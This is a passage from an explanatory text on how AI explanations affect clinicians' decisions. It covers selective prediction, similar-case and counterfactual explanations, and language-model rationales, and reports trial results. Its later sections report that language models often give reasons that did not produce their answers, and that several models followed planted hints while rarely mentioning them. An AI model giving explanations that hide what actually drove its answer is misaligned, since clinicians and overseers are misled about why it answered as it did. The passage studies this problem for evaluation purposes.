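If clinicians can't reliably spot bad predictions, a system could withhold them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tried this with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses, without heat maps. Everyone began with three cases without AI. One group then saw all the model's predictions for six more cases, while for the other group a message that "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong ones. The results cover only the diagnoses on which the system would withhold its prediction, so they aren't comparable with the 73% in the earlier trial:

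| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back almost to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. For respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one.

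The test also favored the method because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and so could hide every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A working system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, probably from its confidence, which was only a modest guide in Chapagai and colleagues' study.

When the wrong predictions were hidden, clinicians who had used decision support before missed needed treatment 2 percentage points more often than without AI, compared with 13 points for those new to such tools. Practice may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

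## Showing similar cases and what would change the result

Attributions and heat maps break a case into inputs or regions, but people often reason from whole cases. A doctor may remember a patient much like this one, or ask whether the diagnosis would stand if one test had come back normal. Similar-case and counterfactual explanations support these two ways of reasoning.

### Finding the nearest cases

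To find similar cases, a program first turns each case into a vector, or list of numbers. Measurements usually need only rescaling. A category such as marital status becomes a row of 0s with a single 1, a text can become a count of each word, and an image can become the numbers a neural network computes from it. The program then measures the distance from the present case to every past one and returns the closest few. The distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two cases' numbers.

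Suppose the invented patient takes 26 breaths a minute and has an upper blood pressure reading of 95. The score counts more than 20 breaths as fast and a reading below 100 as low. To make the two measurements comparable, the program divides differences in breathing by 5 and differences in blood pressure by 10. A past patient with 28 breaths and a reading of 92 is then at a distance of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. These are the six closest past patients:

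| Past patient | Breaths per minute | Blood pressure | Distance | Alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 98 | 0.3 | yes | stayed stable |
| B | 28 | 92 | 0.5 | yes | deteriorated |
| C | 26 | 102 | 0.7 | no | stayed stable |
| D | 23 | 103 | 1.0 | no | stayed stable |
| E | 32 | 86 | 1.5 | yes | deteriorated |
| F | 32 | 79 | 2.0 | yes | deteriorated |

The model predicts that the new patient will deteriorate. If the display shows only past patients who deteriorated, the nurse sees B, E and F, and the prediction looks certain. But the three most similar patients, whatever their outcome, are A, B and C. A and C stayed stable, and A's alert was false. A large hospital could find three matching patients for almost any prediction, right or wrong, so the filtered display is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

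*PCNN* (2023) reports a test in which 60 people judged whether an image classifier had named the right class. Seeing similar images from only the predicted class often led them to accept wrong answers. Adding similar images from other likely classes reduced this over-reliance and raised their accuracy by almost 10 percentage points.

Another option is to show the nearest case from each class, here A and B. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) calls this neutral support, and contrasts it with a persuasive policy that pairs the nearest case from the predicted class with the furthest case from the other. The persuasive pair makes the choice look easy, but when the prediction is wrong, it shows the most similar case from the wrong class and the least similar case from the right one. The neutral pair can mislead more subtly, because showing one patient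 of each kind suggests that both outcomes are equally likely, even if only one alert in five is right. A count over more patients, such as "4 of the 20 most similar patients deteriorated", would correct that impression.

The scaling also affects which cases appear. If the program divided breathing differences by 2 instead of 5, B would drop to third place, and the two nearest patients would both be stable ones. Developers should therefore ask clinicians which differences matter before setting the scale.

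Neighbours found by comparing raw records describe the patients more than the model, since two models with opposite predictions would get the same neighbours. Comparing a network's internal values for each case comes closer to showing which cases the model treats as alike, though unlike the prototypes in a prototype network, these neighbours don't produce the prediction. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, found that neighbours chosen from internal values helped people predict whether a classifier would label an image correctly. There were also signs that the neighbours changed people's own classifications of the image.

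### Examples against highlighted features

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of explanation, similar cases and LIME attributions. Half of their 26 participants judged from census records whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then the same 16 with a model's prediction. Eight of the predictions came with LIME attributions, and the other eight with the two nearest training cases, whatever their outcome. For each training case, participants saw the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the 16 cases so that the model was right on 10 of them.

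| Accuracy | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| People with prediction and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with prediction and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants did more than copy the nearest case's true answer, since always doing so would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for biographies.

Most of the benefit came when the model was wrong. Across both tasks, participants reached the right answer on 34 of 78 wrong predictions with similar cases, compared with 16 of 78 with LIME. The published counts suggest that participants took the model's errors on the neighbours as a warning. They got 20 of 23 right when the model had also been wrong about both neighbours, but only 9 of 33 when it had been right about both. The model was never wrong about both neighbours of a case it predicted correctly,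 so two errors were a dependable warning in this study.

A short message that the model had erred on the two most similar cases might have worked as well as showing the cases, but the study didn't test one. Some participants did use the details, for example by noticing that a biography mentioned the same sort of art venues as two professors' biographies. When participants were wrong at first and the model was right, they ended with the right answer less often with similar cases (62%) than with LIME (71%).

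The study had no AI-only condition, so it can't show how much either explanation added to the prediction. It does show a difference between the two displays, although Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Nearly three-quarters of the participants used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts. A nurse without that experience might take longer to realise what two wrong neighbours imply.

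### A marked region against a comparison image

Comparison cases did worse in a 2022 Johns Hopkins University experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. The physicians read eight chest X-rays and, after looking at each one, saw advice from a simulated AI system, which was right on six of the eight. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either a box around the relevant part of the X-ray or a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand.

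| | Box on the X-ray | Comparison X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

The difference for wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. Physicians accepted both right and wrong advice faster when it came with a box. They didn't rate either kind of explanation as more useful, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the effect.

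The results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because the comparison X-ray always showed the suggested diagnosis, never a rival one, and gave no information about the model's past mistakes. A box also helps by pointing to something easy to miss, which a comparison image can't do. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with the box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with the comparison X-ray.

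A physician who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time. Across all readings, physicians with boxes were right 76% of the time and those with comparison images 71%. Much of the box's advantage may therefore have come from physicians accepting more of the advice, which was usually right. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so either display could have been better or worse than no explanation.

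### Estimating a baby's age from ultrasound

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model's estimates both with and without explanations. Nine British sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The model was a prototype network, and its explanation matched regions of the new image with regions of training images of known age.

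Clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, and practice could also account for it because everyone went through the stages in the same order. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying its estimate.

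The averages hide large differences between clinicians. Six improved when they got the explanations, two of them by 7.1 days. The other four did worse, by 0.4, 1.2, 4.4 and 4.6 days. One of them wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its estimates. One of the two who improved most had agreed with the model on 49% of images before the explanations and on 98% after. That clinician may have improved by deferring to a model that was more accurate than they were, without learning to tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

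The clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations, though with only ten participants the study could easily have missed a real predictor. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved, but a hospital can't use that to decide in advance who should see explanations. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the head and look up the gestational age on a growth chart. One participant complained that the matched regions sometimes came from a different part of the skull, which suggests that the network's measure of similarity differed from the one a sonographer would use.

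### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search through altered copies of the case. For the deterioration alert, the search is:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 30 and x′ containing only allowed changes

Here x is the patient's record, x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the copy's score, and 30 is the alert threshold. The invented patient has all three risk factors and scores 55:

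| Change | New score | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal breathing | 25 | no |
| Normal blood pressure | 20 | no |
| Aged 75 or under | 50 | yes |
| Normal breathing and normal blood pressure | 10 | no |

If distance means the number of inputs changed, setting either breathing or blood pressure to normal is the smallest change that stops the alert. Changing age alone doesn't stop it, and a sensible search would exclude age anyway because a patient can't get younger.

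Using the actual readings breaks the tie, but the result then depends on how the program scales each measurement. On the scale used earlier, going from 26 breaths to 20 is a distance of 6/5 = 1.2, and going from a blood pressure of 95 to 100 is a distance of 5/10 = 0.5, so the answer is blood pressure, which needs the smaller change. If the program divided breathing differences by 15 instead of 5, the breathing distance would be 0.4 and the answer would be breathing.

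When a model has more inputs, many more sets of changes can work almost equally well. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) explained a model that predicts patient deterioration from 55 inputs, each recorded over time, in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. Their search replaced as few inputs as possible with readings from other patients until the predicted risk was no longer in the top 5%. Each resulting explanation changed three to five inputs. There are 341,055 ways to choose four inputs from 55, and several could work equally well. A user who sees only one may take it for the reason behind the prediction.

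DiCE, a widely used program, returns several counterfactuals and favors ones that differ from each other. It also lets the user limit how much each input may change, according to *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*. More counterfactuals show more of how the model behaves but take longer to read, which matters to a nurse who has only 30 seconds.

### Changing the score without helping the patient

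A counterfactual describes how the model's output would change, not how a treatment would affect the patient, as the earlier example of internal bleeding showed. Acting on one can do harm: a strong opioid could stop the alert by slowing the invented patient's breathing, while putting the patient in more danger.

Real systems produce similar answers. One of Brown and colleagues' counterfactuals lowered the patient's predicted risk partly by reducing the oxygen staff were giving. The model had probably learned that patients on extra oxygen tend to be sicker. Turning the oxygen down would lower the predicted risk but could harm the patient.

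Some developers nevertheless present counterfactuals as guidance. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* warns that counterfactuals should respect cause and effect, but also suggests that one showing lower cholesterol and a more normal heart tracing could give patients goals to discuss. In *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system*, users restrict the search to things clinicians can influence, such as the dose of a drug. This restriction makes the result look more like advice but provides no evidence that following it would work. If doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, the model may associate high doses with death, and the search could recommend a lower dose for the patients who most need the drug.

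Refused borrowers, by contrast, want to change the lender's decision. If the decision follows the score and the model stays the same, reaching the figure given in the explanation will change the result. But borrowers must be able to make that change. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) note in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that explanations designed to alter the fewest inputs often suggest nothing people can act on.

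On the ward, a counterfactual is safer as a prompt to check the data. The display could read, "This alert depends on a breathing rate above 20. Count again if the recorded rate of 26 seems wrong." Correcting the reading should change the score, so the nurse doesn't need to assume anything about treatment.

### Counterfactuals with stroke therapists

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew tested counterfactuals with seven therapists and ten people without clinical training. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rated the movement, first alone and then with a model's rating. In one condition they also saw the three most important features according to SHAP. In the other they saw these features plus counterfactuals in words, such as how far a joint angle would have to fall for the rating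 to change. The model was wrong on five of the eight decisions in each condition.

With counterfactuals, the therapists accepted 11 fewer of the 35 wrong ratings but rejected 6 more of the 21 correct ones. These are changes of 31 and 29 percentage points, so the therapists seem to have become more sceptical of all the ratings. The untrained participants were more selective, accepting 28 fewer of the 50 wrong ratings and rejecting 4 more of the 30 correct ones.

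Counterfactuals improved the therapists' results overall because most of the model's ratings were wrong. Few hospitals would use such a model. If therapists reacted the same way to a model that was right 80% of the time, then in every 100 ratings they would accept about 6 fewer wrong ones and reject about 23 more correct ones. They might well trust a better model more, and the numbers are small, but the calculation shows why a fall in over-reliance is not enough to recommend an explanation.

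The counterfactuals also raised the therapists' average time per decision from 49 to 70 seconds. Across both groups, trust in the system fell from 74 to 45 out of 100. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), by contrast, counterfactuals that gave a range of values made people rely on a model more than no explanation did, while those that gave single values made no significant difference. Lee and Chew did not test the AI's rating without an explanation, so their therapists might have made better decisions with the rating alone.

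## Having a language model write the explanation

Users have to interpret attributions, heat maps, similar cases and counterfactuals themselves. A language model can do some of this work and write a rationale that may read like a note from a colleague. How much the rationale reveals about the prediction depends on what the language model was given before writing it.

### Four ways to produce a rationale

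Suppose a hospital wants a written rationale for the invented patient, who is breathing fast, has low blood pressure, is over 75 and scores 55. It could use a language model in four ways (sepsis, in the examples, is a life-threatening reaction to infection):

| Procedure | What the language model receives | Possible text |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining its own answer | The patient's record | "This patient needs urgent review. Fast breathing and low blood pressure suggest sepsis." |
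| Justifying another model's prediction | The record and "55%, alert" | "The alert is appropriate, because fast breathing and low blood pressure suggest sepsis." |
| Putting attributions into words | The Shapley values of 25, 20 and 5, and their baseline | "Risk is 55%, compared with 5% for a patient with none of these signs. Low blood pressure added 25 points, fast breathing 20 and age 5." |
| Citing documents | The record and passages from a search | "The hospital's sepsis guideline recommends urgent review for this combination of signs." |

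A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. When a model explains its own answer, the reasons it gives can therefore influence the answer only if it writes them first. Even then they may have no effect, because the model might have given the same answer without them. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself can't guarantee that the explanation is the real reason for the answer. A nurse can still check the explanation against the patient's chart. If the explanation mentions a fever that the patient doesn't have, the answer may be wrong too.

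A language model that justifies another model's prediction has no access to the calculation behind it. It could write the same sentence about breathing and blood pressure whether the 55% came from those signs, from age alone or from a typing error. In the trial with deliberately biased models, one model linked pneumonia to old age, and its heat maps gave clinicians at least some chance of noticing the fault. A language model given only the X-ray and the word "pneumonia" would probably have written about the lungs, leaving no sign of the fault.

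An explanation written from attributions is as faithful as the attributions themselves, provided that the sentences match them. A program can check this by comparing every factor and figure in the text with the original list. But the language model may add claims that the attributions don't support. For example, they may support "low blood pressure added 25 points", which describes the score, but not "raising the blood pressure would lower the risk", which is treatment advice. For three factors, a fixed sentence with blanks for the numbers would work as well and could not add such claims. A language model is more useful for a long list, which it could group into problems with breathing, circulation and so on. Developers would have to check the groups as well, because contributions of +20 and −18 in the same group would nearly cancel out, hiding two large effects.

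Citations let users check a rationale against a source outside the model. A nurse can open the cited guideline and see whether it recommends urgent review. The citation doesn't show that the guideline determined the model's answer, since the model might have given the same advice without it. Developers can test this by removing the passage and running the model again. The nurse may care more about whether the guideline is current and applies to this patient. A search that returns only supporting documents misleads users in the same way as showing them only the past patients who deteriorated. A guideline also can't show whether someone counted this patient's breaths correctly.

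### Deleting the reasons a model gives

Grading a rationale can't show whether it has fidelity. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's answer can be correct and its reasoning complete even if the reasoning did not cause the answer. To test whether it did, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

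*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then deleted one listed concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormal blood vessel leaving the heart. The mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show a low level of parathyroid hormone, and cited five concepts. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the facial features or the mother's history, but changed when they deleted the heart defect. It also changed when they deleted the other two concepts, DiGeorge syndrome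 and an underactive parathyroid gland. Those two are diagnoses, and neither is among the symptoms that Bolla and colleagues print, so it is hard to know what the deletion removed.

The 23.3% figure could be too low, because a model may use several clues that point to the same answer. Deleting one then changes nothing, just as covering one lung may barely affect the score of a network that detects pneumonia in both. The figure could also be too high, because language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change even when nothing is deleted. OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs without deletions. If the deletion runs were equally random, about 27% of its answers would have changed anyway, and 28% changed with deletions. For Google's MedGemma, the figures were 4% and 23%, so the deletions probably caused most of its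 changes.

Bolla and colleagues also found that deletions changed the answer less often when it was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. Alternatively, the correct answers may have been mostly to easy questions with many clues, while the wrong ones were guesses that any disturbance could change. In either case, a correct answer is not evidence that the stated reasons produced it.

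Agreement between models isn't good evidence either. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. Some of this difference may be in wording, because even repeated runs of one model on one question had few cited concepts in common. A doctor who asks two models for a second opinion may get the same diagnosis for different stated reasons, and shouldn't treat these as two independent arguments for it.

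Stronger models gave a similar result. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions, which the models answered with 86% to 92% accuracy. The researchers blanked out the part of the question behind each reasoning step in turn, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Because the models were usually right, many of the questions probably contained more clues than the models needed, so the low figure is weaker evidence of false explanations than it first appears.

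### Influences a model does not mention

A more convincing test adds a known influence and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question, a sentence that named one of the options as correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the option it named 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT had made only eight mistakes on the 100 questions in the deletion test, so the hint must have changed its answer on at least about 60. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned a wrong hint about half the time.

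The researchers searched the explanations for phrases about the hint, so they may have missed a few indirect mentions, but these are very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Following the hint was sometimes reasonable, since a user who names the answer might know it. But the explanation then gives medical reasons for an answer that came from the user, which is a problem for decision support. If a doctor writes "probably heart failure" in a request for advice, the model may agree and list convincing signs of heart failure. The doctor could easily mistake this for an independent second opinion.

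In another test, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always option B. The models still rarely chose B when it was wrong, so there was no hidden influence for their explanations to omit.

Newer models may not be easier to check. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The finding concerns AI agents in general, not medical rationales, but it gives developers a reason to repeat fidelity tests whenever they change models.

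### A trial with 101 radiologists

A rationale without fidelity might still help a doctor, for example by pointing out a finding that the doctor had missed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. For each of 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, each radiologist saw a short case description with one or two CT or MRI images and typed in a diagnosis.

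The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three each saw a different version of GPT-4's output. GPT-4 had received the same descriptions and images as the radiologists. The researchers prompted it for just a diagnosis in the standard version, a list of possible diagnoses with reasons in the second, and a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation in the third. They left GPT-4's mistakes in.

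| Support | Radiologists | Average length (words) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change from no AI (percentage points, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | | |
| Standard output | 24 | 63 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 209 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 189 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

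Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

Spitzer and colleagues describe the standard output as a diagnosis without explanation, but it could include a brief rationale. In their published example, the output mentions a mass in the patient's eye and others in the liver before giving the diagnosis, which is cancer that had probably spread from the eye. The trial therefore mostly compares longer rationales with shorter ones.

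The "step-by-step" text for the same patient names the diagnosis in its first sentence and gives the reasons afterwards, so those reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis. The text also lists the surgical removal of the eye under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description mentions only the operation and gives no test results from the tissue. A radiologist could have caught that mistake by rereading the case.

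### Better reasons or better answers

The step-by-step prompt also produced more correct diagnoses, 16 out of 20 compared with 15 for the standard output. The effect of one extra correct diagnosis can be estimated roughly from how often the radiologists followed GPT-4:

| GPT-4's output | Standard output | Five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
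| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

About 90% of radiologists gave the right diagnosis when GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 was wrong, about 30% followed it, so at most 70% could have been right. Changing one of GPT-4's answers from wrong to right would therefore raise the radiologists' accuracy on that case by 20 to 90 percentage points, or by 1 to 4.5 points averaged over all 20 cases. That could be a small or large part of the 7.2-point gap.

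When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it equally often with step-by-step explanations and with the standard output. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that step-by-step explanations helped them catch more errors. The clearest difference is that they accepted more correct diagnoses that came with incorrect explanations when the text was step-by-step. This raised their accuracy, but it suggests that they weren't checking the reasoning closely.

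The list of five diagnoses did worse. Radiologists followed its wrong first suggestions 80% of the time when the explanation was incorrect and 63.3% of the time when it was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of named options discourages doctors from thinking of others. The list's first suggestion was wrong in seven cases, while the other formats gave wrong diagnoses in five and four, so the formats' percentages come from partly different cases.

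Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways of accounting for GPT-4's accuracy, with mixed results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether its diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the standard group (P = 0.016). But when they looked only at cases where the output was correct in all three versions or incorrect in all three, the explanations had no significant effect. In those cases, the step-by-step group scored 94.0%, the standard group 89.6%, and the group with five possible diagnoses 95.8%. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most, which is true, but the groups also received output of different quality in the omitted cases.

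Differences between the radiologists could also explain the step-by-step group's lead, since each group had only 23 to 30 people. After adjusting for experience, computer skills and similar factors, Spitzer and colleagues report that the lead over the standard output was 7.0 points and no longer significant (P = 0.081). This may be a misprint, because the same paragraph of their paper gives identical numbers for a comparison with the group that had no AI. If 7.0 points is really the standard output's lead over no AI, the step-by-step group's adjusted lead over the standard output would be 8.1 points (15.1 − 7.0), and no significance test for it has been published. A separate adjustment for decision time and the length of the texts and answers reduced the lead to 2.5 points. That adjustment may be too strict, because extra length is part of what makes an explanation step-by-step.

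The trial is good evidence that step-by-step answers from GPT-4 helped these radiologists more than having no AI. It is much weaker evidence that the explanations, rather than the better answers, caused the improvement. Radiologists rated the three kinds of support as similarly helpful, so their ratings don't show which was the cause. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups.

### Defending another model's diagnosis

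Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, avoided the problem of changing predictions by having a separate image model make the diagnosis and the language model only write a justification for it. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the earlier preprint, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main results for the published version.

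In the first trial, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. The image model was right on ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see its prediction and confidence alone, or to see the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written rationale from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows how far each kind of support changed their accuracy from working without AI, in percentage points:

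| Support | All images | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The order is the same in every column. The explanations that helped most when the model was right did the most harm when it was wrong, as you would expect if they simply persuaded people to follow it. Compared with the prediction alone, written rationales raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the model was wrong. If people always responded like this, rationales would raise average accuracy with any model that was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). However, the differences in overall accuracy between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant. Average accuracy also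 counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm, although the miss is usually much worse.

GPT-4V's instructions help explain why its text was so persuasive. The researchers gave it the image model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons. They told it to go through the standard warning signs of melanoma, skip any without visual evidence and list only those it was certain of. A rationale written this way is likely to leave out evidence against the diagnosis. For one harmless but unusual mole that the image model had classified as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." That description may be accurate, but it could still mislead someone who doesn't know that harmless moles can be uneven.

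Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the prediction was right, poor written rationales still raised lay people's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did. Xu and colleagues suggest that fluent text takes less effort to accept than heat maps or images, which people have to interpret. They acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious rationales might have been less persuasive.

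### Physicians with the same kind of rationale

The second trial gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs, without the patient's history. The main results count only the physician's first diagnosis, which was right 11.5% of the time without AI. The image model was right on about 80% of the photographs.

Physicians gained most from the prediction alone, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points. Written rationales raised it by 17.7 points, the smallest of the four gains. The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). The results therefore don't show that physicians were more or less accurate with the rationales than with the prediction alone.

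The AI's wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that doctors resist bad advice. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician follows bad advice by replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis. To measure resistance, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

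Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them than among physicians. They called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. This definition has a similar weakness, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction and then makes a different mistake also counts as deferential. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect how well they could diagnose without help.

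The physicians' larger problem was often failing to use good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with 80% for the model. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, so many physicians seem to have put the AI's suggestion second or third. They may have been reluctant to rule out other diagnoses, which is reasonable when a photograph is the only evidence.

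The written rationales had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence was more closely related to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This could help in practice if unsure doctors refer patients to a specialist. But the published comparison is with no AI, so it doesn't show that the rationales helped more than the prediction alone.

### Seeing the AI first

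Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output in both trials. Some participants made their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's output and could revise it. Others saw the image and the AI's output together, made a diagnosis, and then reviewed it with the AI's output hidden. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI's output first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong.

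The detailed results are less clear. By the second decision, when everyone had seen the same information, accuracy was about the same in both orders. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age, experience and other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points and occurred with written rationales. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of support and order, so each group had about 19 people and 19 points is roughly four physicians.

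A doctor who reads a convincing rationale first may well find it harder to think of another diagnosis. The results are a good reason to test having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But the results are too uncertain to show that this would prevent many errors, and deciding first also takes time.

### Why the trials differ

The results of the radiology and dermatology trials may conflict less than they seem to. Radiologists appeared to do better with written explanations than with the standard output, with a confidence interval running from a benefit of 0.3 percentage points to one of 14.2. In the dermatology trial, primary care physicians appeared to do worse with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a benefit of 4.4. A benefit of 2 or 3 points would be consistent with both trials.

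If the difference is real, one likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote both the diagnosis and the explanation for the radiologists, so a new prompt could improve the diagnosis as well as the text. In the dermatology trials, the prediction came from another model, and the rationale could only change how people responded to it. That design is therefore a better test of what an explanation adds. When a model explains its own answer, invented or contradictory facts might also show readers that the case for it is weak, while a model instructed to defend a diagnosis will give whatever supports it. Neither study directly compared the two kinds of explanation.

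Expertise probably matters too. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's view that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use the explanation to form one. This fits the lay people's results, but it fits the primary care physicians' results less well, because few of them had the right diagnosis in mind at first. The radiologists were working in their own specialty and had much more knowledge to check the text against.

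The tasks also differed in how readers could check a rationale. The radiologists could compare a statement about a patient's symptoms with the written history. The skin trials provided only a photograph, and whether a mole's border is irregular is partly a matter of judgement. On a hospital ward, a nurse can compare the text with the chart and measure again, so she or he should catch more errors of fact, but would still have trouble noticing what a rationale had left out.

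To separate these causes, researchers could show radiologists the same diagnoses with and without step-by-step text, and have the language model explain its own diagnoses in some cases and another model's in the rest. They should also use newer models, because both studies used GPT-4-generation models, which current models far surpass. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but flaws in its rationales for the remaining errors might be harder to spot. If lay people responded as they did to GPT-4V and the prediction was right 95% of the time, written rationales would raise their average accuracy by about 4 points over the prediction alone (0.95 × 4.8 − 0.05 × 6.5). But they would still be more likely to accept the wrong predictions than if they had seen no rationale.

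## Testing whether the explanation is true to the model

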